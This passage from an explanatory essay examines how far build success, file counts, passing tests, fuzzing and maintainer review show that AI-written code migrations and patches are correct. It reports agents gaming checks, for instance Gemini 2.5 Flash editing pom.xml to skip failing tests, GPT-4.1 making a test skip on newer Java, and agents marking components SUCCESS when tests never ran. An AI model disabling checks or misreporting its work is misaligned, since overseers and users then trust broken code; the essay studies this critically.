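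| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.9% | 13.7% | 10.7% | 19% |
| OpenRewrite | 54.4% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 13% |
| o3-mini | 52.2% | 36.9% | 27.8% | 53% |
| Arcee Coder-Large | 51.3% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 41% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did best at every gate, but about a third of the projects it got to compile failed a later gate. About 25 projects passed their tests but failed the coverage gate.

Some projects compiled and then failed their tests without any change in behaviour. Maven's compile command doesn't compile the tests, so test code that no longer compiles causes a failure only at the testing stage. An outdated testing library can also stop the tests before they check anything. The fall from 79.8% at compilation to 63.2% at testing therefore shows how much work remained after a successful build, including these test problems as well as silent changes in behaviour.

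OpenRewrite transforms code by fixed rules, without a language model. Its drop from 54.4% compiling to 7.0% succeeding is the steepest in the table, but the comparison puts it at a disadvantage. May and colleagues point out that it was designed to save developers time, not to finish a migration alone. They also counted the 69 of 228 projects it couldn't parse as failures. Of the other 159, it compiled 78.0% and succeeded with 10.1%.

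OpenRewrite is also the only entry that lost no projects at the coverage gate. It applies its rules and stops, whether or not the project builds, so it has no reason to disable tests. The agents kept editing until the build command succeeded, and all of them lost projects at that gate. This is what we would expect if the false successes come from optimising for a successful build, not merely from measuring it.

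### What happens to the ranking

Ranking the eight models by compile rate alone would get the top three for overall success right, but the order below them changes a lot. o3-mini and Arcee's model have the lowest compile rates, yet they come fourth and fifth in overall success. DeepSeek-V3 has a higher compile rate than o3-mini (55.9% against 52.2%) but a much lower overall success rate (10.7% against 27.8%).

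DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini differ by only about eight projects in how many compiled, and a second run could easily reverse their order by chance. The difference in successful projects is about 39, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The safest reading is that the compile rate did not distinguish the two agents, even though one succeeded 2.6 times as often as the other.

The reversal doesn't carry over to Java 21 either. o3-mini compiled 40.4% of the projects and succeeded with 4.5%, while DeepSeek-V3 compiled 50.4% and succeeded with 12.4%, so DeepSeek-V3 was ahead on both measures. Compile rates sometimes rank agents correctly, but an evaluator who has only compile rates can't tell when they do.

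May and colleagues used a language model to classify the failed attempts, and agreed with 19 of the 20 classifications they checked by hand. Over 70% of DeepSeek-V3's failures came from the agent's own behaviour, such as repeating the same steps in a loop, inventing commands or making unproductive edits. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 more often failed because of actual incompatibilities between Java versions and libraries.

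### Three migrations that passed

Three of the migrations that May and colleagues describe in detail passed their build even though they were incomplete. In the DaisyDiff project, for example, two unit tests were incompatible with Java 17. Instead of fixing them, Gemini 2.5 Flash edited `pom.xml` so that the build skipped both.

The instructions forbade the agents from deleting or commenting out tests and specified the Maven command that would determine success. Gemini 2.5 Flash technically obeyed the ban, since both tests were still in their files, and the command succeeded.

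In native-lib-loader, a test assumed that Java's built-in class loader was of a particular type and used reflection to call one of its non-public methods. This worked on Java 8, but no Java specification guaranteed it, and the class loader has been of a different type since Java 9. The compiler couldn't detect the problem because the method's name was a string. GPT-4.1 wrapped the call in a condition that skips the test on newer versions of Java. The test still exists and still reports success, but the code it used to run is now untested.

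The project ddd-leaven-v2 contains a component that tracks order shipments. o3-mini updated the libraries and removed every compilation error, but the framework could no longer find that component when the program ran. Another part of the program caught and logged the resulting exception, so the test passed and o3-mini accepted the result. The only sign of the problem in the evaluation was a drop in coverage, which occurred because the tracking code never ran.

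May and colleagues count all three cases as reward hacking. That seems right for the first two projects, where the agent disabled a check. In ddd-leaven-v2, the agent only failed to read a log, as a tired programmer might. But this case is the worst of the three for a shop that depends on the program, because a working feature is gone.

FreshBrew's percentages depend on its set-up. Each agent attempted each task once, with a single set of instructions, and all the models are from 2025 or earlier, so the success rates no longer describe current agents. The projects are popular, well tested and, by design, hard to migrate. Their high test coverage matters most here, because the later gates could not have caught anything without it.

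### MigrationBench and projects with few tests

Most projects have fewer tests than FreshBrew's. *MigrationBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,916 Java 8 projects from GitHub and found no tests in 4,814 of them, nearly half. In those projects, `mvn verify` has no tests to run and shows little more than `mvn compile` does. The remaining 5,102 projects form the benchmark, and half of those have at most two test cases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that for any line that no test runs, the full verification amounts to compilation.

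Their criteria overlap only partly with FreshBrew's. For a "minimal" migration to Java 17, a project must meet four conditions:

- `mvn verify` succeeds on Java 17.
- The compiled files carry the version number of Java 17, which rules out a project that still builds for Java 8.
- The names of the test methods are the same as before.
- The number of test cases that run has not fallen.

In a "maximal" migration, the project must also use the latest major versions of the libraries it depends on. This requirement measures how modern the project is, but not whether it behaves as before.

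MigrationBench sets conditions on test names and test counts to stop agents from removing or disabling tests, so May and colleagues are too harsh when they write that it lacks the necessary safeguards against reward hacking. Of the three FreshBrew cases, these conditions would probably catch DaisyDiff, where two tests no longer run. They would probably miss native-lib-loader, where the test keeps its name and still counts as one test, and ddd-leaven-v2, where the tests are unchanged. FreshBrew's coverage gate is better suited to catching those two, but FreshBrew does not check the version of the compiled files. A team that runs its own migrations could use both sets of conditions, since none of them takes much work to check.

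Liu and colleagues also measured how much the tests affect the success rate. On 300 harder projects, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved a minimal migration in 71.67%. When they replaced the verification with `mvn compile` and dropped the two conditions on tests, the rate rose to 97.67%, a difference of 78 projects.

### Newer models and harder migrations

Better models haven't closed the gap between compiling and working correctly on harder tasks. Pavuluri and colleagues tested five agents from early 2026 on 204 migrations between the Java frameworks Spring, Quarkus and Jakarta EE. Each result had to compile, start up on the target framework and then pass tests of what a user could observe, such as web pages and stored data. On the smaller applications, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 compiled most often, in 93% of the migrations. Only 28% started up, and it had the lowest average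 test pass rate of the five agents, at 7%. Gemini CLI had the highest, at 15%, and compiled in 87% of the migrations. Only one migration by any agent passed its full test suite.

In the same experiment, Pavuluri and colleagues ran every agent with two sets of instructions, one in a single long prompt and one split into "skills", which are separate files of guidance and tool descriptions. With skills, Claude Code's compile rate on the smaller applications rose from 47% to 93%, but its test rate fell from 12% to 7%. The other four agents' compile rates rose by 50 to 70 points, while their test rates rose by only 6 to 13. Someone who chose instructions by compile rate would have overestimated the improvement for all five agents, and would have picked the version with the lower test rate for Claude Code.

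These results call for caution because each agent again had one attempt per task. Also, about half of Claude Code's test-stage failures on these applications fall under "network / infrastructure", which could mean that the agent's migration made the program unreachable or that the test environment had a problem.

### When correct code fails to build

A failed build can also mislead. Rabbi and colleagues worked with 6,164 code translations. About 600 of GPT-4o's translations failed at first, and the researchers inspected 150 of these failures by hand. They called a failure "evaluation-induced" if the program compiled and passed its tests after they corrected the settings without editing the translated code.

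A typical case is a C program that takes a square root. C compilers often need an explicit instruction to include the library of mathematical functions:

```
gcc file.c -o file         # may fail: no code found for sqrt
gcc file.c -o file -lm     # builds
```

Evaluation scripts tend to compile every program with the same short command, which doesn't link extra libraries such as those for encryption or very large numbers. A correct translation that needs one of these libraries then fails to build, and the evaluator records an error by the model. Time limits also cause false failures when a Python translation has to finish within a limit set for a fast C++ program.

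Other failures are hard to attribute to the model or the evaluator alone. Models sometimes put a sentence such as "here is the solution" before the code, which the compiler treats as a syntax error. When the prompt explicitly asked for only code, this happened in under 1% of cases for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder and in about 5% for Magicoder. Rabbi and colleagues report these failures separately from faults in the evaluation set-up.

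The study doesn't report what share of all failures was false, so nobody can use it to correct published success rates. Around 600 of GPT-4o's 6,164 translations, just under 10%, were counted as failures, so even if all of them were false, its true success rate would be at most 10 percentage points above the measured one. For the inspection, three people each judged a different part of the sample, so no one knows how often they would have agreed.

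Such faults also occur outside translation. Liu and colleagues found that the central server from which Maven downloads libraries restricts heavy use, which makes builds fail for reasons unrelated to the code. Chen Kuang Piao, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring with LLMs*, studied real refactorings by human developers, starting with 145 confirmed examples from earlier research. They could compile the versions before and after the change for only 35 of them, and reached 53 by confirming more examples from two projects that did build. The 110 they couldn't compile were also real commits by working developers, and may have failed only because of an old library or a missing tool.

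Evaluators are more likely to find false failures than false successes, because a failed build gives them a reason to investigate. Building the original program first, with the same set-up, catches many false failures. If the original doesn't build either, the set-up is probably at fault.

### What a build does establish

In a compiled language, with the right settings, a failed build is enough to reject a change, because there is no new program to compare with the old one. The check is also quick and takes little effort. In the ScarfBench experiment, 57% of the attempted migrations to Jakarta EE failed to compile, and nobody had to start a server or write a test to reject them.

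A successful build rules out certain defects in all the code it compiled, including lines that no test runs. In Java, none of that code calls a method that doesn't exist in the libraries used for the build. In Rust, code outside unsafe blocks doesn't use memory after releasing it, provided that the unsafe blocks are sound. Tests rarely give such broad assurance. But this assurance covers only the files in the build, and every use of TypeScript's `any` type or silenced error weakens it. An evaluator who relies on a build should therefore also check for changes to the build settings and new suppressions.

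As with the repair loop, a successful compilation is weaker evidence the more often an agent's code compiles anyway. Because a migration that doesn't compile can't succeed,

```
P(success | compiles) = P(success) / P(compiles)
```

Learning that a project compiles raises the chance of success from 7% to 13% for OpenRewrite on Java 17, but only from about 72% to 73% for the agent that Liu and colleagues tested, which had a compile rate of 97.67%.

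## What does the number of files changed show?

Counting changed files takes even less effort than running a build, because a version-control system, which stores the history of a project's files, shows how many files each change touched. But the count doesn't show how the change affects the program. A one-file change to how the invoice program rounds alters customers' totals, while correcting a spelling mistake in a comment at the top of 500 files has no effect that users can see.

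People use file counts to support four different claims, and each rests on its own assumptions.

| Use | Typical claim | What would need to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress | "We have migrated 3,000 of 4,000 files." | The remaining files are about as hard and as important as the finished ones, and the finished ones work. |
| Size of an achievement | "The agent refactored 189 files." | The edits were difficult, and the result is right. |
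| Modularity | "We split one huge file into thirty." | A programmer can understand and change one piece without opening the others. |
| Warning sign | "This small change touched forty files." | The change really is small, and all forty files had to change. |

### Easy files first

In *The Pulse*, a software engineering newsletter, Gergely spoke to the manager who leads developer productivity at Asana, which makes project-management software. Asana had over 4,000 test files that relied on Enzyme, an outdated library for testing web interfaces, and wanted to move them to a newer one, React Testing Library. The team began in 2024 and used the language models of the time to migrate about 25% of the files, choosing those that were easiest to migrate or that developers updated most often.

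The first 25% of the files probably took less than 25% of the work, because the team did the easy files first. But developers may already have had more than 25% of the benefit, since the finished files included the ones they used most. In the same phase, the team also improved its test data and coverage measurement, which made later tests easier to write but did not increase the number of files changed.

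Asana then gave the rest a low priority and expected to finish in about five years, at a cost of roughly $6 million. The team based that estimate mostly on a file count, multiplying a generous time for migrating one file by hand by the 3,000 or so files that remained and by an engineer's hourly rate. Gergely thinks the result is probably too high, partly because ten files take less than ten times as long as one. The team eventually finished in two weeks using OpenAI's Codex agent, with about $12,000 in model and infrastructure costs and a week and a half of engineering work.

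Airbnb did the same migration on about 3,500 test files. Covey-Brandt's *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* describes a pipeline in which a language model rewrote each file and then repaired it until it passed its tests and the style and type checks. The first full run completed 75% of the files in four hours. The rest would have taken another 80 minutes at that rate, but the team needed four more days to reach 97%, retrying many of the remaining files 50 to 100 times. Engineers then spent a week fixing just under 100 files by hand.

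Airbnb kept a better record than a count of changed files. Its scripts added a comment to each file giving the status of every step, for example that eight of ten tests passed and the type check had not yet run.

Airbnb counted a file as complete when its new tests passed. A test that checks less than the old one would pass too, and fifty retries give a model plenty of chances to write one. Covey-Brandt reports that the migration kept the tests' original intent and the overall code coverage, but gives no figures for either.

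Changes vary in importance as much as in difficulty. When GitLab (2026), a code-hosting company, replaced the system that limits how often users can do things, it began with five heavily used limits, including the one on signing in. The next group covered 95 places in the code, but GitLab calls the first group the high-stakes test. The count can also reach 100% before the program works. In the rewrite of the JavaScript tool Bun, agents had translated all 1,448 files before anything worked.

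### Thirty-four successes

Progress counts also depend on who decides that an item is finished. In *I Used AI Agents to Migrate 44 Angular Components*, Leonhardt describes a migration in Spartacus, SAP's software for online shops. He wanted to move 44 components, which are the parts of a page in the web framework Angular, to a new way of handling forms. He migrated two simple components by hand, wrote down the rules, and had an orchestrating agent start a separate agent for each component.

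After one evening, 34 components were marked SUCCESS, five had failed, and five had been skipped because the new system had no equivalent for a feature they used. The success rate was 77%, or 87% excluding the skipped components.

Leonhardt then ran an adversarial review, looking for faults in the changes, and found that SUCCESS meant only that an agent had finished and no immediate type-level error remained. Several of the agents' working copies didn't have the project's dependencies installed, so the tests couldn't run there. The agents mentioned this as a warning but still reported success.

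The review also found changes in behaviour that no test had caught. In a form for creating customers, an agent had replaced Spartacus's own check of e-mail addresses with Angular's built-in one. The old check accepts `email@[123.123.123.123]` and rejects `email@example`, and the new one does the reverse. In another component, a check that also cleared part of the screen now ran at a different time and could remove an alert right after it appeared.

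Nobody knows how many of the 34 components preserve behaviour, because finding faults in some doesn't show that the rest are correct. Leonhardt now recommends migrating four or five components at a time and stopping for human approval after each batch. If the tests can't run, the status should be ABORT. This is one developer's report on one project, but a status that names the check behind it ("types pass, tests not run") is easy to add and would have prevented the misunderstanding.

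### A change to 189 files

A large count can also be presented as a headline result. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, Abenhaïm (2026) reports that an agent changed 189 files of a 717,725-line program in three days, for $2,430, and that no human reviewed the code. The program is an AI coding agent that runs inside an editor. Before the change, closing the panel that displayed a running request ended the request. Now the request continues in the background, and the user can reopen the panel and watch the rest of the response arrive.

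Abenhaïm calls the 189-file change a refactoring, but it deliberately alters observable behaviour, since closing the panel now does something different. An earlier step, which touched 99 files, was closer to refactoring in the strict sense, because the agent moved existing code into a reusable library with no visible effect. The project's history labels the 99-file change "refactor" and the 189-file change "feat", for feature.

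The paper reports that the agent's first specification listed 110 files, the final one listed 160, and the finished change touched 189. The total of 288 includes 99 files from the earlier step, but any file changed in both steps is counted twice, so the number of distinct files could be as low as 189.

The phrase "no test oracle" in the paper's title means that no earlier test described the new behaviour. Several checks did take place:

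- The agent compared its written specification with the source code 14 times and made about 85 corrections.
- After writing the code, it fixed the remaining type and unit-test errors. It then compared the code with the specification 17 times and made 116 corrections, stopping when two audits in a row found nothing.
- Only then did a person start the program. Abenhaïm tried the new behaviour by hand, and used the software for roughly thirty further sessions without observing a bug.
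- The project's older unit tests ran after the change and showed no regression.

The older tests check for the old behaviour, so this change had more evidence behind it than the title suggests. However, Abenhaïm does not report whether the agent edited any of those tests when it fixed the unit-test errors.

The two audits that found no defects are weaker evidence than they look. The fifth audit of the code found only two defects, but the next ten found 62 more. The fifteenth, just before the two empty ones, found ten. Every audit used the same agent in a fresh session, so a fault that its model tends to overlook may survive any number of audits. A reader of *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* asked Abenhaïm how he knew that the agent had chosen correctly where the requirements left a choice open. He answered "I don't" and said the task was too complicated for him.

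Abenhaïm's company distributes the agent, and he acknowledges that this is a single, self-reported case without a comparison. He has published over 1,500 pages of logs and specification, and anyone can download the software and test it by closing a panel. This is good evidence that the main feature works, but it doesn't show how often such changes succeed.

### The chance that every file is right

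Suppose that each of the 189 files is right with probability 0.99, and that the files are independent of one another. The chance that all of them are right is

```
0.99^189 ≈ 0.15
```

or about 15%. On average, 1.89 files would be wrong. For a 95% chance that everything is right, the probability for each file would have to be about 0.9997, which allows one faulty file in roughly 3,700.

Files in the same change are seldom independent. A script may apply one rule to all 189 files, and if that rule has a 99% chance of being right, there is a 99% chance that every file is right and a 1% chance that every file is wrong. The average number of wrong files is still 1.89. If we know only that each file has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right could therefore be anything from 0 to 99%.

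Dependencies between files can also cause faults that a reviewer can't see by reading one file alone. For example, one file may start sending prices in cents while another still expects euros. If the 189 files have 200 such connections, and the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting each one wrong, independently of any other error, the chance that the whole change is right falls from 15% to 12%.

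GitLab's migration had links of this kind. The team put 95 places in the code behind one pair of switches, which avoided about 190 edits to settings files but meant that all 95 shared a rollout. The new system had run alongside the old one for days, and their results had matched. After the team switched to the new system, a new connecting component turned out to drop an identifier for some users who weren't signed in.

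Similar arithmetic applies to the claim that Abenhaïm observed no bug. If 9.5% of sessions had a fault, thirty sessions in a row would still be free of faults about one time in twenty. A fault that occurs once in 200 sessions has an 86% chance of not appearing in thirty. Rare faults matter here because the task involved race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two events happens first. These figures assume that the user notices every fault and that the thirty sessions resemble everyone else's. Abenhaïm writes that no amount of testing or use proves the absence of hidden defects.

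### Small changes that touch many files

After the release, Abenhaïm revised one decision about the interface and had to change only one source file and its tests. He suggests that this could be a sign of clean architecture. One change is weak evidence, but the idea is sound, and the best use of a file count is to check how many files a later change affects. If thirty files in a shop's program each round prices in their own way, a new rounding rule needs thirty edits, and missing one leaves customers with inconsistent totals. Having all thirty files call the same function reduces the work to one edit.

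*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), an article on Martin Fowler's website, treats a rising number of files changed for a small adjustment as one of the first signs that AI-generated code is getting harder to maintain. In a dashboard that an AI agent built almost from scratch, changing how users select a date range required edits to over 40 files. A later review found that this was because the code passed the dates and another setting separately through every level of the program. The agent had created an object to hold them together but used it in only some places.

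The count works as a warning because the developer knew how small the change was from the user's point of view. It is less useful without that knowledge. Renaming a widely used function may touch hundreds of files in a well-designed program, and fixing the scattered dates would itself touch dozens of files once, so that later changes touch fewer. A high count is therefore a reason to look at the code, and a team learns more from it by comparing similar small changes over several months. The evidence for using the count this way is one developer's experience with a small application, but the reasoning doesn't depend on AI.

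The number of files changed would stop being a useful metric if someone made a low count the goal. If the whole program were in one file, every change would touch only that file. An agent could also copy a function instead of editing the shared version, which keeps the count low for that change but adds another place to edit later.

The same article gives a reason not to treat the number of files as evidence of modularity. Its author limited the length of files and functions, and the agent responded by splitting code into smaller parts. Much of this was useful, but in the user interface, values now had to pass through a growing chain of small components. Adding another value means editing every component in the chain. Someone who splits a large file can check whether the split helped by counting how many of the new files the next few changes touch.

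### More files, slightly more releases

File counts measure volume, as do lines of code and commits, which are saved sets of changes. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared these measures for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similar developer from exactly a year earlier, and looked at the difference between the two 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

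| Weekly measure | Level with AI tools, relative to without |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files touched | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The number of files touched rose by 290%, commits by 180% and releases by 30%, so judging these tools by files touched would show a gain nearly ten times the gain in releases. For OpenAI's Codex, excluding work the agent submitted by itself, files touched rose by 186% while releases rose by 0.2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

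Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to human bottlenecks. People still have to review changes and prepare releases, and more code speeds that up only a little. Demirer and colleagues also say the tools may inflate some of the measures, since coding agents tend to write longer code for the same result.

The comparison has limits. Each combined figure adds up estimates from partly different groups of developers, and autocomplete users in 2022 were much more active than later adopters. The release figures come only from developers who had published a release shortly before adopting a tool, and the coding data cover only public projects. The additional edits may also have been worthwhile despite the low figure for releases, since refactoring doesn't aim to produce a release and a team could rightly spend a month improving a program's structure without releasing anything. Still, the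 low figure shows that nobody can infer the amount of finished software from the number of files touched.

Some companies report volume together with an outcome. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce claims AI agents cut a 231-day migration to 13 days*, Salesforce says merged pull requests per developer rose by 79% in a year while incidents fell by 5%. Together, the two figures are more informative than the first alone, although nobody outside the company has verified either.

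### One change or four hundred

Even if nobody inflates the count, it depends on how people divide their work. Salesforce's agents migrated 33 parts of an interface in five pull requests, one of which contained 21 parts. With one request for each part, the same work would have counted as 33 pull requests instead of five. tianpan.co's *AI-Assisted Codebase Migration at Scale* (2026) gives three counts for a year of migration work at Google: 39 migrations, 595 code changes and 93,574 edits.

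Google splits large changes on purpose. Wright explains in *Large-Scale Changes* that the biggest change engineers can submit in one piece gets smaller as a codebase and its staff grow, because somebody is always editing one of the affected files. A tool called Rosie therefore divides a large change along project and ownership boundaries, and each piece is tested, reviewed and submitted separately.

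Suppose an edit affects 10,000 files and Rosie splits it into pieces of 25 files each. The history then contains 400 small changes instead of one large one, although the code ends up the same. Measuring achievement by the number of changes would inflate it 400-fold, and a check for changes that touch too many files would find nothing unusual. To recover the edit's real extent, an evaluator has to group the pieces that belong together and count each file once.

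Google splits large changes to make them easier to test. Wright notes that the cause of a failed test is fairly easy to find in a change of 25 files but very hard to find in one of 10,000. False alarms also become more likely as more tests run. If a change triggers 1,000 tests and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at random, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure unrelated to the change. Google's tool ignores tests that have recently been unreliable because Google considers the tool's automatic edits more trustworthy than those tests.

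The process also determines when a migration is complete. Some of Google's migrations end when the old system is gone. Others cover only the most valuable uses and leave the rest to disappear over time, so a migration may be finished when only 60% of the files have changed. Meanwhile, engineers copy old examples into new code, which adds to the files that need migrating. Google flags new uses of an outdated component during code review. Without such a check, a team can migrate fifty files in a month and have as many left as when it started.

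## How far do passing tests close the gap?

A test runs the program, so it can catch a wrong total in code that compiles. That makes a passing test better evidence about behaviour than a successful build or a file count. But each test covers only one case, with an input and an expected result that somebody had to choose. In the invoice example, no test included the kind of invoice on which the program loses a cent.

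*SWE-ABS* (2026), a paper on strengthening the tests used to check AI-written fixes, describes two weaknesses of test suites. A coverage gap means that no test runs the affected code. A semantic blind spot means that the tests run the code but still pass when the answer only looks right. For example, a test that only checks that an invoice total is positive runs the rounding code but passes on both versions.

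Some arithmetic shows how little a small sample can establish. Suppose a refactoring changes the output for a share p of all inputs, and a test suite consists of n inputs drawn at random. The chance that every test misses the change is

```
(1 − p)^n
```

If the change affects 1% of inputs and test inputs are chosen at random, a suite of 8 tests misses it 92% of the time, a suite of 21 misses it 81% of the time, and a suite of 1,000 misses it about once in 23,000 tries. Eight well-chosen tests can do much better than this, because a good tester tries inputs such as zero, an empty list and the largest allowed value. But the tester chose those inputs with the old code in mind, and a refactoring can introduce special cases that the old code didn't have.

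### Comparing 3,538 refactorings with their originals

Differential fuzzing replaces a few chosen tests with thousands of inputs generated automatically by a fuzzer, and uses the old program's outputs as the expected results.

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, used this method to find out how often language models change behaviour when they refactor, and how many of those changes existing tests miss. They proceeded as follows:

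1. They took small Python programs from three public collections of programming exercises, using all 164 from HumanEval and 100 each from MBPP and APPS. HumanEval and MBPP contain single functions, while APPS contains whole programs.
2. They asked six models to make each program faster and, separately, to simplify it. With 364 programs, this gave 4,368 refactorings. The instructions told the models to return the code unchanged if they couldn't improve it safely.
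3. They removed refactorings that timed out or had compilation errors, which left 3,538.
4. For each of these, a fuzzer generated 2,000 inputs for a function or 1,000 for a whole program. The inputs had to satisfy constraints on what the program accepts, which GPT-4 had proposed and people had checked in an earlier study.
5. They classified a refactoring as non-equivalent if a single output differed from the original's.
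6. They ran the collections' own tests on the non-equivalent refactorings to see how many passed.

| Collection | Average tests per program | Refactorings compared | Changed behaviour | Of these, passed every test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 (22%) | 69 (21%) |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 (25%) | 42 (22%) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 (32%) | 91 (22%) |
| All three | | 3,538 | 933 (26%) | 202 (22%) |

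The share of refactorings that changed behaviour ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Mistral's open model Codestral. It was about 26% whether the models were told to simplify a program or to speed it up.

APPS has seven times as many tests per program as MBPP, yet its tests missed about the same share of the changes. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the APPS tests are redundant and follow similar paths through the code. The APPS programs are also more complex, which leaves more room for faults that tests miss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more tests.

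One of the paper's counts must be wrong. A hundred APPS programs, six models and two instructions give 1,200 refactorings, but the paper compares 1,265. The percentages in the table don't depend on the number of programs, so they may still be right.

### How many passing refactorings are wrong

The 22% is the share of behaviour changes that the tests missed. A developer whose tests have just passed needs a different figure, the share of passing refactorings that changed behaviour. Dristi and Dwyer don't report it, but their counts give a lower limit. The fuzzer found no difference in 3,538 − 933 = 2,605 refactorings. Even if all of those passed their tests,

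```
refactorings that pass          ≤ 2,605 + 202 = 2,807
share of these not equivalent   ≥ 202 / 2,807 ≈ 7.2%
```

If the differences the fuzzer found are real, the true share can only be higher. Any of the 2,605 that failed a test would reduce the number of refactorings that passed, so the 202 would make up a larger part of the total. Any that passed but differ on an input the fuzzer never tried would add to the 202. The share would be lower if some reported differences don't matter, for example because a program may return its results in any order. The lower limit is 5.6% for HumanEval, 6.8% for MBPP and 9.6% for APPS.

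Tests therefore close much of the gap in this experiment. Among refactorings that ran, 26% were known to be wrong. Among those that also passed their tests, the figure falls to about 7% if nearly all of the 2,605 passed. At that rate, about three in every forty refactorings that pass their tests would still change behaviour.

These rates don't carry over directly to large projects or current agents, because the programs are short Python exercises and all six models are well behind the best models of late 2026. Five are open models with 13 to 32 billion parameters, and the sixth is GPT-4o, from 2024. Better models would probably break fewer programs. It's harder to guess whether tests would miss a smaller share of the remaining faults, because a better model may mainly avoid the obvious mistakes that tests find easily.

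The 26% may also understate how often actual edits went wrong, because a program returned unchanged counts as preserving behaviour. Dristi and Dwyer don't report how often models returned programs unchanged.

Finding no difference doesn't prove equivalence either, because a fuzzer, like a test suite, checks only a sample of inputs, though a much larger one. If a change affects one input in a thousand, a thousand random inputs will miss it 37% of the time, and two thousand will miss it 14% of the time.

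### Patches that pass without being correct

Researchers have studied tests for longer in automated code repair than in refactoring. A repair tool tries to fix a known fault and, apart from that fix, must preserve the code's behaviour, as refactoring must. Researchers call a patch, or proposed code change, plausible if it gives the right outputs for every input in the test suite, but a plausible patch may still be incorrect.

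The repair tool GenProg, which was influential, and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE, show why the distinction matters. Each generated many small changes to a faulty program and was meant to accept only those that passed the tests. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches that the tools' developers had reported in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. Most were not even plausible. They failed the tests but had been accepted because of errors in the evaluation set-up. The overwhelming majority were incorrect. According to Qi and colleagues, the typical accepted patch was equivalent to a single edit that deletes functionality.

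Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only delete functionality. They report that it produced at least as many plausible patches as the three earlier tools, and at least as many correct ones. Deleting the code that fails makes the failing test pass, and if no other test needs that code, the whole suite passes.

### Stopping a crash and fixing the fault

AI agents write far better patches than GenProg did, but a similar gap remains. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, tested agents on 112 real security-relevant bugs from 84 open-source projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. The researchers, who work at Northwestern University, put each patch through four checks:

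1. The project still builds.
2. The input that used to trigger the crash no longer does so in ten runs.
3. The project's existing tests pass.
4. The tests that the maintainers added along with their own fix also pass.

The agents never saw the maintainers' fix or its tests. In the main comparison, three generations of Claude models worked in the same set-up. The last column covers the patches that passed the second check.

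| Model | Crash stopped | Existing tests pass | Maintainers' new tests pass | Crash stopped, new tests fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 |

Opus 4.7 stopped about 90% of the crashes but passed the maintainers' tests on only about 61% of the bugs. Counting only crashes would make the model appear to have nearly solved the task.

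The column for existing tests is the closest to how people usually check a refactoring, but it is the weakest measure of these patches' quality. A project normally passes its own tests before anyone changes it, so a model could score close to 100% by changing nothing.

Existing tests can miss a faulty patch, as they did for a bug in PHP's `range` function, which builds a list of values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed the program because PHP treated the empty list as text. The maintainers corrected the condition that decides whether the endpoints are text. A more defensive patch leaves that condition alone and reports an error just before the crash would occur, unless both endpoints really are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But the defensive patch also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP should accept by converting the text `'0'`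 into a number. Only the test that the maintainers added reveals this fault.

Le and colleagues also gave the agent more information. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test the C and C++ projects, it stopped 92% of the crashes instead of 72%, but its pass rate on the maintainers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%, or from seven bugs to nine. In Go, showing it the code that triggers the crash raised the share of crashes it stopped by 26 points and its pass rate on the maintainers' tests by 6.5 points. As in the repair loop, the measure that the agent could check for itself improved much more than the target. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller changes could be noise.

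Le and colleagues acknowledge that the maintainers' tests can be too narrow, so that a correct patch fails, or incomplete, so that a faulty one passes. They excluded bugs whose fix came without a meaningful new test, so their sample probably favours well-maintained projects.

Scores based on crashes have risen further with newer models. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of 300 security repairs in SEC-bench, which provides one crash-triggering input for each bug. It cautions that the agent may have memorised the developers' patches, because the bugs are public, and that a patch that passes with one input may only suppress that crash or may break something else.

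### What maintainers would accept

Instead of adding tests, researchers can ask a project's maintainers whether they would accept a patch. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, did this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model receives a description of a real problem and writes a patch, and an automated grader runs tests on it.

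METR had four active maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written patches as they would any contribution. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. METR didn't tell them who had written which patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which had been accepted before. METR used this figure as a baseline to account for how strict and inconsistent the reviews were. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, METR counted that as 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below their automated grader score, compared with 35 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in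 their decisions.

Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or was poorly written, for example verbose or at odds with the project's standards. Tests can't be expected to detect poor code, so the 24 points overstate how much wrong behaviour the tests missed. But code quality is half of the target for a refactoring, so rejections for poor code would count too.

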